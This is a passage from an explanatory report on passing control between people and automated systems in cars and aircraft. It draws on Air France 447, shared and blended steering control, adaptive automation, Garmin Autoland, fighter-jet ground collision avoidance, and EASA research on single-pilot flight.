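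This appears to be a change of plan, because Mercedes had told WardsAuto that it was developing a later Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h). That system would have needed duplicate steering, braking and power supplies. Such backups are expensive, but if the brakes fail, the car cannot rely on a driver who may need 10 seconds to respond. Mercedes also cited the difficulty of certifying Level 3 state by state in the US.

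BMW gave commercial reasons. Its head of development, Joachim Post, said in March 2026 that there was not enough demand to make Level 3 profitable, BMWBLOG reports. BMW's system did not work in roadworks, rain or temperatures below 3°C. The Level 2 system on its new iX3 costs 1,450 euros, less than a third as much as the Level 3 option. *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026) reported in November that BMW still was not offering Level 3 but was continuing to develop it. Stellantis shelved its programme in 2025 because of cost, the difficulty of validation and limited consumer interest, according to S&P Global.

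UN approval has not been enough to create a market. United Nations treaty records list 57 parties to Regulation 157, but S&P Global reports that only a few countries, such as Germany, Croatia and the Czech Republic, have put the expanded Level 3 rules into national law. The cars were expensive and their automation could seldom be used, so few people had much occasion to take over. None of these carmakers cited customers taking over badly as a reason.

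China is moving in the other direction. It conditionally approved two Level 3 models in 2025, and on 4 August 2026 it published a mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles, GB 44721-2026, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. 蔺 (2026), in *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测*, reports that the standard requires automated systems to drive at least as safely as a competent, attentive person. It also specifies when a car must begin a minimal risk manoeuvre and how to carry it out. Manufacturers must explain the system's limits to users, including when the user's role changes.

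Under the Chinese standard, a Level 3 car must also monitor the driver's ability to take over. Cameras and seat sensors can detect whether the driver is present, awake and facing forwards. It is much harder to determine whether the driver could understand a closing lane and a lorry alongside within 10 seconds, and methods for assessing this still work poorly on people who were not in their training data. Ji Xuehong, an automotive researcher at North China University of Technology, nevertheless expects Level 3 cars to reach large-scale use in China by 2027.

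## Why are some handovers abrupt, and how can they be made gradual?

A Level 3 car normally keeps driving for at least ten seconds after alerting the driver to take over. Other machines hand over control without warning. On 1 June 2009, the autopilot of Air France flight 447 switched off over the Atlantic at night. A little over four minutes later, the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 228 people on board.

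### Air France 447

The aircraft, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, was cruising at 35,000 feet. The captain had left to rest a few minutes earlier, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. The autopilot was keeping the aircraft level and on course through light to moderate turbulence. The autothrust, a companion system, had just reduced engine power slightly to slow the aircraft.

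An airliner's computers calculate its speed from the air pressure in small tubes on the outside of the aircraft. Ice crystals blocked these tubes, and the calculated speeds fell sharply and disagreed with one another. The autopilot and autothrust need at least two sources that agree, so both switched off.

The aircraft also began to respond differently to the pilots' control sticks. Normally, its computers keep the wings from meeting the air at so steep an angle that they lose lift, or stall, even if a pilot holds the stick fully back. Without reliable speed readings, the computers changed to a mode called alternate law, which has a stall warning but no stall protection. The aircraft also handled differently in roll. Neither co-pilot had trained in flying by hand at high altitude.

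| Time since the autopilot switched off | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | One co-pilot says "I have the controls" |
| 2 s | The aircraft has banked 8.4 degrees, although nobody has moved the sticks |
| 11 s | The other co-pilot says "we've lost the speeds" and mentions alternate law |
| 46 s | The stall warning becomes continuous and sounds for 54 seconds |
| About 1 min | The speed displays agree again, and the aircraft reaches its highest point, about 38,000 feet |
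| 1 min 37 s | The captain returns, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| 4 min 23 s | The recordings end |

The pilot flying tried to level the wings with large stick movements and also pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute, lost speed and stalled. Investigators attributed the first sharp pull to surprise but could not establish why he kept the nose up. Neither co-pilot mentioned the stall warning. The initial fault lasted about a minute, and the crew lost control of the aircraft in less time than that.

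### Why the handover was so abrupt

An automatic controller can conceal a growing problem by correcting for it, as Bainbridge warned in 1983. Suppose ice builds up on one wing. The autopilot applies a little more correction each minute and keeps the aircraft level, so the pilots see nothing wrong until the autopilot reaches its limit and they must deal with the whole problem at once. On flight 447, the autopilot had been correcting for turbulence, which may be why the aircraft banked so quickly after the handover. But concealment mattered less than in the wing example, because the speed readings failed only about a second before the handover.

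The crew also lost the autopilot, the autothrust and the stall protection within seconds, in the middle of a quiet cruise. A pilot who had lost only the autothrust could have managed engine power while the autopilot kept the wings level.

The crew then had to work out what the aircraft would still do for them. Mode confusion is a mistaken belief about which mode a machine is in, and so about how it will behave. The pilots at Nagoya, who fought an autopilot set to climb, had this kind of confusion. *The H-Metaphor as a Guideline for Vehicle Automation and Interaction* (Flemisch, Adams and colleagues, 2003) quotes a question that airline pilots often ask about their automation: "What is it doing now". It also notes that manufacturers tended to add a new box for each new function, often without an overall plan for the cockpit.

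On flight 447, the screen showed consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot, but no message that the speed readings were unreliable. The pilot flying may not have taken in the change to alternate law. If he believed that the aircraft could not stall, the stall warning would have seemed false.

Two other features made the aircraft's state harder to read. The flight director, a pair of bars that shows the pilot where to steer, disappeared and came back by itself. Before the fault, the bars had guided the pilots to hold their altitude, but at one point the bars came back in a mode that aimed for a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. Neither pilot called out the change. The stall warning stopped whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers then rejected the readings it depended on. Lowering the nose, which was the right thing to do, could therefore bring the warning back.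 At least twice, the pilot seems to have reacted by pulling up again.

### Matching the controls before the switch

When one machine hands over to another, engineers can avoid a jolt by matching the new controller's output to the old one's just before the switch. This is called matched or bumpless transfer. Suppose a car's main computer is steering at 3 degrees and its backup calculates that the angle should be 1 degree. At the switch, the software adds 2 degrees to the backup's output so that the steering stays at 3 degrees, then reduces the added amount to zero over a few seconds.

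A person's hands also need to start in the right place. If the automation turns the steering wheel itself, the wheel is already at 3 degrees when the driver takes hold of it. Many aircraft sticks do not match the automation's input in this way. Flemisch and colleagues note that some, including those in Airbus aircraft, are simple sprung devices that give pilots feedback only about their own inputs. A pilot who takes hold of one cannot feel what the autopilot was doing.

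The A330 did have a form of matched transfer for its engines. When the autothrust switched off, the engines stayed at their current power, which avoided a sudden surge or loss. A message flashed, and a chime was due to sound every five seconds until a pilot took over the thrust. But the autothrust had just been slowing the aircraft, so the engines stayed at 84% on the fan-speed scale when level flight needed 95%. The pilot corrected this about 13 seconds later. Matching preserves whatever the old controller was doing, including a temporary adjustment it would soon have reversed.

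### Blending the two controllers

Blending moves control across over several seconds by mixing the two inputs:

u = (1 − λ) × machine + λ × person

Here u is the steering the car applies and λ is the person's share, which rises from 0 to 1. Suppose a car is holding 3 degrees of steering against a steady side wind. Because the car has been correcting for the wind, the driver hasn't noticed it and starts with no steering. After one second the driver notices the drift and starts adding 1 degree per second.

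| Time | Driver's steering | Car's steering if released at once | Car's steering if blended over 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0° | 0° | 3° |
| 1 s | 0° | 0° | 2.25° |
| 2 s | 1° | 1° | 2° |
| 3 s | 2° | 2° | 2.25° |
| 4 s | 3° | 3° | 3° |

For a full second after a sudden release, the car has 3 degrees less steering than it needs. With blending, it is never more than 1 degree short. However, a smaller drift is harder to notice. If the driver does nothing, the blended steering still reaches zero after four seconds, and the car drifts off as it would after a sudden release, only later.

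Blending also weakens the driver's steering. One second into this handover, the driver's share is a quarter. If the driver sees a pedestrian that the car has missed and steers 9 degrees, the car applies only 4.5. A firm turn of the wheel therefore has to end the blend immediately.

Shehmar, Taylor and Hashemi (2025), in *An Adaptive Transition Framework for Game-Theoretic Based Takeover*, compared several ways of raising the driver's share. Ten people drove a simulator, and the researchers fitted a mathematical model to each person's steering. They then simulated these models taking over at 120 km/h during a lane change. The handover took five seconds, except in one version that gave the driver everything at the start. (The method adjusts how much weight each party's goals carry, which has a similar effect to mixing their steering.)

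The sudden handover produced the largest errors. In a double lane change, sharing control equally for five seconds reduced the error by 10.6%. The best version gave the machine more authority whenever the driver strayed from the planned path. It also roughly halved the range of steering for one modelled driver in the single lane change.

These results favour gradual handover, but the comparison was biased towards it. The error score included the driver's own steering, so any scheme in which the machine helped steer had an advantage. The best version also never gave the driver more than half the authority before the end of the five seconds, when it handed over the rest at once. It treated any departure from the machine's path as the driver's mistake, so a driver swerving around something the car had not detected would lose authority when they most needed it. Shehmar and colleagues planned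 to test the system with live drivers next, but they have not yet published such a test.

A gradual handover can also help the traffic behind. Cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) lets cars exchange data so that they can follow one another closely. *Human-Machine Shared Control Approach for the Takeover of CACC* (2024) found that speed varied less when such a car gradually returned control of its speed to the driver than when the driver took over directly. The method could keep disturbances from growing along the line of cars only while the driver's share of control was below 32.7%, so it only delayed the problem.

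All these schemes need a machine that can still do the task. The A330's autopilot could not have shared control in its usual way for another ten seconds, because it had no reliable airspeed reading. But the crew's procedure for this fault was to set a suitable nose angle and engine power, neither of which depends on that reading. An autopilot could in principle do the same for half a minute while the pilots find out what is wrong.

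### Sharing control through the wheel

When a computer mixes the driver's inputs with the machine's, the driver cannot easily tell how much of the car's movement is their own. Haptic shared control avoids this because the driver and the machine push on the same wheel or stick, so the driver can feel what the machine is doing and push back.

Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011), in *Haptic shared control*, describe a steering wheel that behaves as if a spring were pulling it towards the angle the car recommends:

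force on the wheel = stiffness × (recommended angle − actual angle)

Suppose the stiffness is 0.2 newton metres per degree. If the car's recommended steering angle is 3 degrees against a side wind and the driver holds the wheel straight, the driver feels a pull of 0.6 newton metres. At half the stiffness, the pull is 0.3 newton metres. With no stiffness, the driver steers alone. If the stiffness is high enough, the driver cannot move the wheel and the car in effect steers itself. A designer can therefore hand control to the driver gradually by reducing the stiffness to zero over a few seconds. The driver will also have felt the effect of the wind through the wheel before the handover.

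Experiments have found clear short-term benefits. Griffiths and Gillespie reported in 2005 that guidance of this kind improved lane-following by at least 30% and reduced the need to look at the road by about 29%. But when they put obstacles in the system's recommended path, people hit more of them with guidance than without it.

Abbink's laboratory made the steering wheel less stiff when an obstacle appeared ahead, so that drivers could choose which way to go. The guidance then helped them along the new path. In a simulator, drivers with this help crashed less often than drivers without it and responded at least 100 milliseconds faster.

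The stiffness is hard to choose because a stiffer spring gives more help but is harder to overrule. *Haptic shared steering control with an adaptive level of authority* (Zwaan, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2019) reports that drivers prefer weak guidance. An earlier system by Abbink and Mulder made the spring stiffer as the car moved away from the centre of the lane, but this increased the forces between driver and machine when the driver wanted a different path. Drivers who were happy to be slightly off centre had to push against the wheel.

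Flemisch and colleagues proposed the horse as a model for this kind of control. A rider on a tight rein directs the horse closely. On a loose rein, the rider can read a map while the horse avoids the trees, and can feel what the horse is doing through the reins and saddle. A horse that is unsure where to go may slow down and try to regain the rider's attention. A vehicle built this way would let its operator tighten their grip to take more control and loosen it to give control back. Flemisch and colleagues acknowledge that riding takes substantial training and that horses make mistakes.

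Researchers later built a version for a flight simulator. If the pilot maintained a firm input on a loose rein, the system switched to a tight rein. *Towards cooperative guidance and control of highly automated vehicles* describes prototypes for cars and an alternative in which the driver uses a special control to order whole manoeuvres, such as a lane change.

Abbink and colleagues point out that most of the early experiments compared shared control with driving unaided. For handovers, the more useful comparison is with automation that takes turns with the driver. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, using 24 drivers in a simulator. The car overtook slower traffic on a country road at 50 km/h, and in each automated run it failed to detect a motorcyclist and steered into their path. Drivers had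 to correct it by pushing against the guidance or by applying enough force to switch the automatic steering off.

Drivers reacted much faster with shared control than when they took turns with the machine (a difference of 1.3 standard deviations) and had slightly more time left before a collision (about a third of a standard deviation). The two modes did not clearly differ in how smoothly the car moved or in how hard driver and machine pushed against each other. The researchers detected reactions differently in the two modes, which may explain part of the difference in reaction time. They also left warnings out of both, so a commercial turn-taking system might do better than the one tested.

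### Who is in charge of a shared wheel?

Critics of shared control object that it blurs responsibility. If a person and a machine are both turning the wheel, it may be unclear after a crash whose steering caused it. One driver in George's study felt less responsible when the wheel seemed to force certain moves, and when the car could have finished the manoeuvre alone.

But taking turns did not make responsibility clear either. Another driver felt less responsible when taking turns because their hands had little to do. Several drivers disliked the abrupt takeovers and the effort of adjusting after them. On average, drivers felt more in control with the shared wheel.

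Abbink and colleagues' answer resembles Inagaki's soft protection, since the driver can always overpower the machine. But this does not ensure that the driver notices when the guidance is wrong, as the collisions in Griffiths and Gillespie's experiment show. A recording of both forces could at least show afterwards which way the driver and the machine were each pushing. Abbink and colleagues also acknowledged that nobody had properly studied whether people who use the guidance for a long time come to rely on it too much or lose their skill.

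### When an adaptive system keeps switching

Adaptive automation can turn one abrupt handover into many. Suppose a system helps an operator whenever a workload score exceeds 70, and the help lowers the score by 20. When the score reaches 75, the system starts helping. The score drops to 55, so the system stops helping, and the score returns to 75. The task keeps passing between the operator and the system, even though the operator is just as busy throughout. This switching would be at least a nuisance in a cockpit, but Pope and colleagues used it in the laboratory to find out which brain-wave index followed engagement best.

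Hysteresis prevents this by using a lower threshold for switching off than for switching on. In the table below, the system checks the score once a minute and sets the help for the next minute. One version uses a threshold of 70 for both, while the other switches help on above 70 and off below 45.

| Minute | Score without help | One threshold: measured score and decision | Two thresholds: measured score and decision |
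|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60, stay off | 60, stay off |
| 2 | 72 | 72, switch on | 72, switch on |
| 3 | 75 | 55, switch off | 55, stay on |
| 4 | 76 | 76, switch on | 56, stay on |
| 5 | 74 | 54, switch off | 54, stay on |
| 6 | 68 | 68, stay off | 48, stay on |
| 7 | 64 | 64, stay off | 44, switch off |

The single threshold causes four switches and leaves the operator without help in minute 4, the busiest minute. The pair of thresholds causes only two switches, because the gap between them, 25 points, is larger than the 20 points by which the help lowers the score. If the lower threshold were 60, the system would still switch off in minute 3 and the cycle would continue.

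A designer therefore must know how much the help lowers the score, which will differ between people. If the help lowers one operator's score by 35 points instead of 20, the gap of 25 is too small. A wider gap is safer but leaves the help on for longer after a busy spell, which may bore the operator.

A minimum holding time limits how often the system can switch if the thresholds are wrong. If it must keep each setting for at least two minutes, it cannot switch more than 30 times an hour. It may still cycle between settings, but slowly. The limit should not apply in an emergency or when the person asks for control.

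The steering system in George's experiment had a very short holding time, which applied only when control returned to the automation. As soon as the driver applied more than 0.2 newton metres of torque, the automation gave up all its authority. It regained authority gradually, starting only after the driver's torque had stayed below that level for more than a second. This gave the driver immediate priority and kept the automation from cutting in and out during a turn. But only the automation's return was gradual, and the drivers' complaints about abrupt takeovers suggest that the sudden release was a problem too.

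It is unclear how quickly adaptive systems settle in practice. In *Adaptive function allocation for human-machine systems*, Lagu tracked the level of automation over time and found no strong evidence that it stabilised within 30 minutes. Many laboratory trials are shorter than that, so they may measure people working with a system that has not settled yet.

In a separate experiment, Lagu compared triggers based on performance and on heart rate, and combined each with either a complete or a partial change in who did what. Adaptation reduced errors overall, but partial changes triggered by heart rate led to about 114% more errors than the other combinations, so changing less of the task at a time is not always better. This may be because heart rate is an ambiguous signal and a partial change makes it harder for people to keep track of which parts are theirs.

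### What each switch costs

Even a well-timed switch takes some effort from the person. Rowan (2023), in *Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences*, investigated this at the US Naval Postgraduate School with 120 people in three experiments of 40. Only the last experiment changed the automation during a trial. Its participants, nearly all military officers, spent 20 minutes tracking a target, managing fuel, watching gauges and answering radio calls. Every five minutes, on a fixed timetable, either the tracking switched between manual and automatic or the workload changed.

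Rowan compared people's pupil size before and after each change. Pupil size differed when he compared the 5, 15 or 30 seconds on either side, but not when he compared 60 seconds or more. He concluded that switching temporarily raises workload. Performance was no worse in the 30 seconds after a change than in the 30 seconds before it.

The evidence is modest. Averaging over a full minute would hide a brief effect, so the result doesn't show exactly when the extra effort ends. Pupil measurements were also an uncertain guide to workload in this experiment, since only the left pupil differed reliably between the easy and hard conditions. Some of the reaction may also have been to the change in difficulty or the display rather than to the effort of taking over a task.

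If the disruption after a switch does last about 30 seconds, it limits how often a system can practically adapt. A system that switched once a minute would disrupt its operator half the time, and one that switched every ten minutes would do so 5% of the time. The limit would be stricter for drivers, who can take longer than half a minute to steer steadily again. A system should therefore not turn help on or off for only a small benefit.

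### Confirming who has control

Pilots use a spoken routine to pass control to each other. In a common version, one pilot says "You have control", the other takes hold and answers "I have control", and the first confirms this before letting go. The overlap, when both pilots briefly have their hands on the controls, is important.

The routine prevents two mistakes. Each pilot may think the other is flying, so that nobody is, or both may fly at once and work against each other. Flight 447 came close to the second mistake. About a minute and a half after the autopilot switched off, the co-pilot who had been reading the messages said "controls to the left" and took priority for his stick without announcing that he was taking over. The other co-pilot took priority back almost immediately, also without announcing it. Near the end, both moved their sticks at the same time. Neither pilot could easily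 see the other's stick movements, so speech was the main way to find out about them.

Machines can follow a similar routine by keeping control until they have checked that the person is ready. The UN rules require this when a Level 3 driver has only taken hold of the wheel. The A330's autopilot, by contrast, had already switched off when the pilot said "I have the controls".

The co-pilots exchanged control correctly at that moment, because one acknowledged the other's call. Both knew who was flying, but neither knew what condition the aircraft was in. A fuller routine would also confirm what has failed and which protections remain. On flight 447, a single spoken message could have done this: "Autopilot off. Speeds unreliable. No stall protection."

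## Can a machine safely take over from a person who is failing?

On Air France flight 447, the autopilot switched off and two conscious pilots had to take over. When a pilot faints or a driver falls asleep, control has to pass from the person to the machine, and the person cannot confirm the handover. The machine needs a rule for acting without that confirmation, and the person needs a way to take back control if the machine was wrong.

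### Garmin Autoland

Garmin Autoland can fly a light aircraft or small business jet to an airport and land it without a pilot. These aircraft often carry only one pilot, so a passenger may be the only other person who can help. AIN's *NTSB* (2026) reports that in 2024 a passenger landed a King Air, a twin-engined turboprop, after its pilot had a fatal cardiac arrest in flight.

A pilot or passenger can start Autoland by pressing a button, or it can start by itself. *Emergency Autoland* (Franklin, 2021), an article for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), explains that the avionics monitor the pilot's activity, the aircraft's attitude and the cabin pressure. If the pilot has not touched the panel or controls for a certain time, the screens display "Are you alert?", according to AOPA, the US pilots' association. If nobody responds, the aircraft descends to an altitude where people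 can breathe without extra oxygen, and the landing sequence begins. After a loss of cabin pressure, the system skips the question and starts the descent at once, because people at high altitude can lose consciousness within seconds.

Autoland then works through these steps:

1. It looks for a suitable airport within 200 nautical miles (370 km) that has a satellite-guided approach. It weighs fuel, runway length, terrain and weather, which takes no more than 0.8 seconds according to Twin & Turbine.
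2. Within 15 seconds of activation, the screens and loudspeakers start telling the passengers what is happening.
3. It sets the aircraft's transponder to the emergency code and sends a mayday call on the frequency the pilot was using. After 25 seconds, it broadcasts the words "pilot incapacitation", the destination, the runway and the expected landing time.
4. It flies around known terrain and bad weather to the start of the approach. If the aircraft is too high or too fast, it circles first. It then extends the flaps and landing gear.
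5. It raises the nose just before touchdown, brakes to a stop on the runway and shuts down the engines.
6. It warns other aircraft by radio that the runway is blocked.

The pilot can cancel all this at any time by pressing the autopilot key or the disconnect button on the controls once, according to AviationPros' *Garmin Revolutionizes the Aviation Industry with the First Autoland System*. A frightened passenger might do the same by accident, so the screen then shows how to restart the system.

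Autoland cannot follow instructions from air traffic controllers, so they have to move other aircraft out of its way. It may fail if the aircraft has a mechanical fault or runs out of fuel, or if a passenger's feet block the rudder pedals. Over an ocean, it may find no airport in range, and then it flies straight and level while it keeps searching.

### The landing in Colorado

On 20 December 2025, a King Air B200 took off from Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* gives the account of the operator, Buffalo River Aviation. The cabin rapidly lost pressure as the aircraft climbed through 23,000 feet. The pilots put on their oxygen masks, and the emergency descent system and Autoland engaged automatically. Autoland chose Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver.

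Tracking data in AOPA's *King Air autolands in Colorado* show that the aircraft turned north-east and descended to 18,000 feet, where it was still flying level over high ground at 2:05 p.m. According to AVBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)*, the system normally brings an aircraft down to 15,000 feet after a loss of pressure. The King Air probably stayed higher because of the mountains.

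On the airport's tower frequency, a computer voice announced "pilot incapacitation" and a landing in 19 minutes. Nobody on board the King Air speaks on the recording of that frequency. Ryan Barstad, a pilot who had just left the same airport, heard similar broadcasts on the emergency frequency. He then heard a man, apparently speaking through an oxygen mask, say they had lost cabin pressure. The man made a couple of calls and went quiet.

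The controller treated the King Air as an aircraft without a working radio, kept other traffic away and cleared it to land on any runway. It landed at about 2:20 p.m. and stopped on the runway, as designed. Two people climbed out, and neither needed treatment. Controllers told other pilots to expect the airport to stay closed for at least 30 to 60 minutes.

Both pilots were conscious throughout. The operator said they chose to leave the system on while monitoring it and were ready to take over if it malfunctioned. It said their reasons were cloud, ice, mountains, a pressure loss they could not explain, and the "binary (all-or-nothing) function" of the emergency systems. In *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision*, Ryan quotes the operator as calling the decision "conservative judgment".

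The operator has an interest in how that decision looks, and its account does not explain the silence on the tower frequency. People on board can use the radio during an Autoland flight, and doing so delays or cancels the automatic message. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, said in December 2025 that it was investigating. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, was still deciding whether to investigate. Neither appears to have published findings since.

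The flight showed that Autoland could complete a real emergency landing beside high mountains. It did not test whether the system can recognise a sick pilot, because a cabin-pressure sensor triggered it. One success also says little about reliability, since a system that failed half the time would have had an even chance of landing this aircraft. The test programme is stronger evidence. Garmin had made 800 flights with the system by the spring of 2019, according to Twin & Turbine. But even if all 800 had gone perfectly, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 270. (After a run of successes, statisticians estimate this upper limit by dividing 3 by the number of trials.)

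The episode also exposed two weaknesses in the design. First, the system broadcast that the pilots were incapacitated, when it had only measured a loss of pressure. A message such as "Cabin pressure lost, automatic landing in progress" would have been true whether or not the pilots were conscious. Second, the pilots had to accept or refuse all of the automation together. They might have wanted the automatic descent but preferred to choose the airport and talk to the controllers themselves.

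More evidence will come slowly. By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft had Autoland, but Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, knew of only one real emergency use. This is about what one would expect from how rarely pilots are incapacitated. Roelen, Simons and colleagues (2024), in *Report on Pilot Incapacitation Management*, estimate that professional pilots aged 55 to 64 suffer between 0.06 and 1.04 sudden and complete incapacitations per million flight hours. If each of the 2,500 aircraft flew 200 hours a year with a pilot from this group, the fleet would see one case every 2 to 33 years. Private pilots may be less healthy, which would make cases more frequent.

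### Fighter jets that avoid the ground

The automatic ground collision avoidance system, or Auto GCAS, acts when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, without diagnosing what is wrong with the pilot. Fighter pilots can black out in a hard turn because blood drains from their heads, become disoriented, or concentrate so hard on a target that they forget their height, but the correction is the same in every case.

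The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began to pull up now, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. When the path is about to touch a safety margin above the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up hard. It gives control back to the pilot once the aircraft is clear of the ground. The intervention lasts a few seconds.

The system needs no time to react, so it can wait longer than a pilot could before pulling up. A jet diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres per second loses 125 metres of height every second. A pull of 5 g, five times the force of gravity, levels it out after it loses about another 210 metres.

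| Method | Height at which it must act, without a safety margin |
|---|---|
| Automatic pull-up at 5 g | 210 m |
| Warning to a pilot who takes 2 seconds to react, then pulls 5 g | 460 m |
| Automatic pull-up at 2 g | 800 m |

The system limits nuisance activations, which are pull-ups the pilot did not need, mainly by acting late. Fighter pilots often dive towards the ground on purpose and recover at the last moment, so a system that acted at 460 metres would interrupt many safe attacks. The developers therefore ranked avoiding collisions third, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way. The pilot can also override the system.

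The US Air Force has credited Auto GCAS with saving more than ten F-16 pilots since it entered service in 2014. These cases are convincing because an aircraft seconds from the ground with an unconscious pilot would very likely crash without intervention. The system can still fail if its map or its estimate of the aircraft's position is wrong.

Roelen and colleagues report that the F-35 also has the system and that researchers have tested versions for military transports and bombers. Transports and bombers cannot manoeuvre as violently as fighters, so their pull-up is gentler and has to begin much higher, as the table shows. At that height, the pilot is more likely to have the situation under control.

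### One pilot awake and one asleep

An airliner has two pilots, so one can take over if the other collapses. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot sleep during the cruise while the other flies alone, which would reduce the number of pilots needed on long flights. European rules already allow a pilot to nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to recover. The proposed rest periods would last two to two and a half hours.

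EASA commissioned the Dutch and German aerospace centres to find out whether flying with one pilot at the controls could be as safe as flying with two pilots awake. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Zon and Roelen, 2025) combines literature reviews, interviews with industry, a survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. Zon and Roelen went through the events that can occur in cruise, from a passenger's illness to an engine failure, and considered what would change with only one pilot at the controls.

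**Detecting that the lone pilot is unwell.** Today, the other pilot has to notice when a colleague is unwell. They can spot pale skin, sweating or a strange decision, and can ask what is wrong. In a 1971 study of simulated subtle incapacitation, colleagues took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to notice, and 90 seconds on average. Zon and Roelen use that average as the standard for an automatic monitor, and found no equipment that met it.

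Roelen and colleagues reviewed the sensors one by one and concluded that no single instrument covers every kind of incapacitation. A sensitive setting gives many false warnings, while a cautious one may not react until the pilot has been asleep or dead for several minutes. Medical privacy law and pilots' objections may also rule out monitoring heart or brain signals.

Some airliners monitor the pilots' use of the controls. Boeing's version shows the message "PILOT RESPONSE" if nobody has touched certain switches for a set time. But a healthy pilot may have nothing to do for long stretches of a cruise. Airbus worked on a similar monitor in the early 2000s, and a study with 28 pilots on 28 flights found that control inputs alone were not enough to detect fatigue reliably.

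A manufacturer suggested that cabin crew could check on the pilot regularly. If they came every 15 minutes and the pilot collapsed at a random moment, the average delay before they found out would be seven and a half minutes, five times as long as with a colleague in the next seat. They could also miss subtle changes in behaviour, and cargo flights have no cabin crew.

A survey of European pilots drew 6,300 usable responses. Of the 4,161 pilots who described a specific kind of incapacitation or impairment, 39% mentioned fatigue and 28% mentioned stomach illness. These figures count mentions rather than events, and pilots who had a bad experience may have been more likely to answer. Still, they suggest that a monitor for airline cockpits should be good at detecting sleepiness, since heart attacks are much rarer.

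Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of sleep inertia" and Task 6*, put five crews in an A320 simulator. The pilots arrived at 3 a.m. after about three and a half hours of sleep, and at 6:30 the first officer lay back to rest while the captain flew alone. Four of the five captains reported high fatigue while flying alone, and several thought they had briefly fallen asleep. They could not have coffee or food, which they would normally use to stay awake. No crew flew the same route with both pilots awake for comparison, so the early start may explain much of the captains' fatigue.

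One captain said that a tired pilot who has been flying alone could be a bigger problem in an emergency than the one who has just woken up. Captains also moved around less and made fewer calls to avoid waking their colleague.

People are often groggy and think poorly just after waking, which is called sleep inertia. The research reviewed for the EASA project suggests that it can last up to 35 minutes. Fischer and colleagues tested its effect by interrupting three of the five rest periods after 67 minutes with news that the destination airport had closed. An engine caught fire three minutes later, when the first officer had been awake for about four minutes. The other two crews had the same fire about an hour after the first officer woke.

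| Average time from the start of the fire | Two crews, long after waking | Three crews, just after waking |
|---|---|---|
| Press the fire button | 0.9 min | 1.0 min |
| Use the first extinguisher | 1.0 min | 1.2 min |
| Use the second extinguisher | 1.8 min | 2.0 min |
| Clear the fire warning | 2.3 min | 6.1 min |

Both groups took about the same time to complete the urgent steps. The last step isn't urgent, and one crew that needed 11 minutes accounts for most of the difference. But in one of the three interrupted crews, the first officer judged himself unfit to help, and the captain did both jobs.

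The researchers wanted ten crews, each flying both versions, but could recruit only five in ten months. They measured mainly speed, but sleep inertia usually harms accuracy more. The woken pilots whose sleep they could record had been in light sleep. Someone woken from deep sleep in the middle of the night would probably do worse.

Niedermeier and Buch ran the second experiment in an A350 simulator in Munich (*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, 2025). Zon and Roelen report that one lone pilot, handling a passenger's medical emergency, at first chose an unsuitable airport. The crew corrected the error only when the other pilot returned. Pilots who called their colleague early had a lower workload than those who waited. Most participants found it hard to follow a rule that kept the woken pilot from helping for a fixed time, particularly if that pilot was the captain.

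A sudden loss of cabin pressure leaves even less time. At 35,000 feet, a person without oxygen can act usefully for only 15 to 30 seconds. In that time, the resting pilot would have to wake up, understand the alarm and put on a mask. Zon and Roelen doubt that the pilot could always do this, and assume that the aircraft would begin the descent by itself, as the King Air did.

### What the study concluded

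Zon and Roelen concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated". The main obstacles were detecting incapacitation, sleep inertia, and the loss of cross-checking, in which each pilot catches the other's mistakes. They also raised the problem of toilet breaks, since healthy pilots go on average a little more than two hours between visits and a lone pilot has to stay strapped in.

The conclusion rests on missing evidence and does not prove that the idea is unsafe. Manufacturers argue that automation already lets one pilot handle long stretches of cruise, and that new systems, procedures and training would cover the rest. They told the researchers that the aircraft would monitor its pilots but gave no details of the equipment, so nobody could assess it. The burden of proof remains with the manufacturers because they are asking to remove a safeguard that works.

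Pilots' representatives are more sceptical. In an aeromedical paper hosted by a pilots' union, Simons and Maher (2025) object that suitable sensors are missing or unreliable, and that data from today's long flights with extra pilots cannot be used to predict how bored or sleepy a lone pilot would become. At a 2024 workshop, Juan Carlos Lozano of the international pilots' federation pointed out that the pilot left alone could be a first officer with the minimum experience. Ney Ricardo Moscati of the manufacturer Embraer also had doubts, and questioned whether pilots could sleep on command (Ferraiuolo, 2024, *Second Stakeholder Engagement Workshop Minutes of the Meeting*).

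Gilbert reports in *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* that EASA now wants the benefit of new cockpit technology to be proven in ordinary two-pilot flights first. This order is sensible because a second pilot who is awake can check every alarm from a monitor against what they see, and a missed case does no harm.

### Cars that stop for an unresponsive driver

A driver using Level 2 assistance is supposed to watch the road all the time, so a long lack of response is a warning sign. Roelen and colleagues describe systems that take control if the driver has not used the accelerator, brake or steering wheel for a set time. Typically, the car first shows a message, then sounds an alarm and may jerk the brakes. If the driver still does nothing, it switches on the hazard lights and slows to a halt. Some models also call the emergency services.

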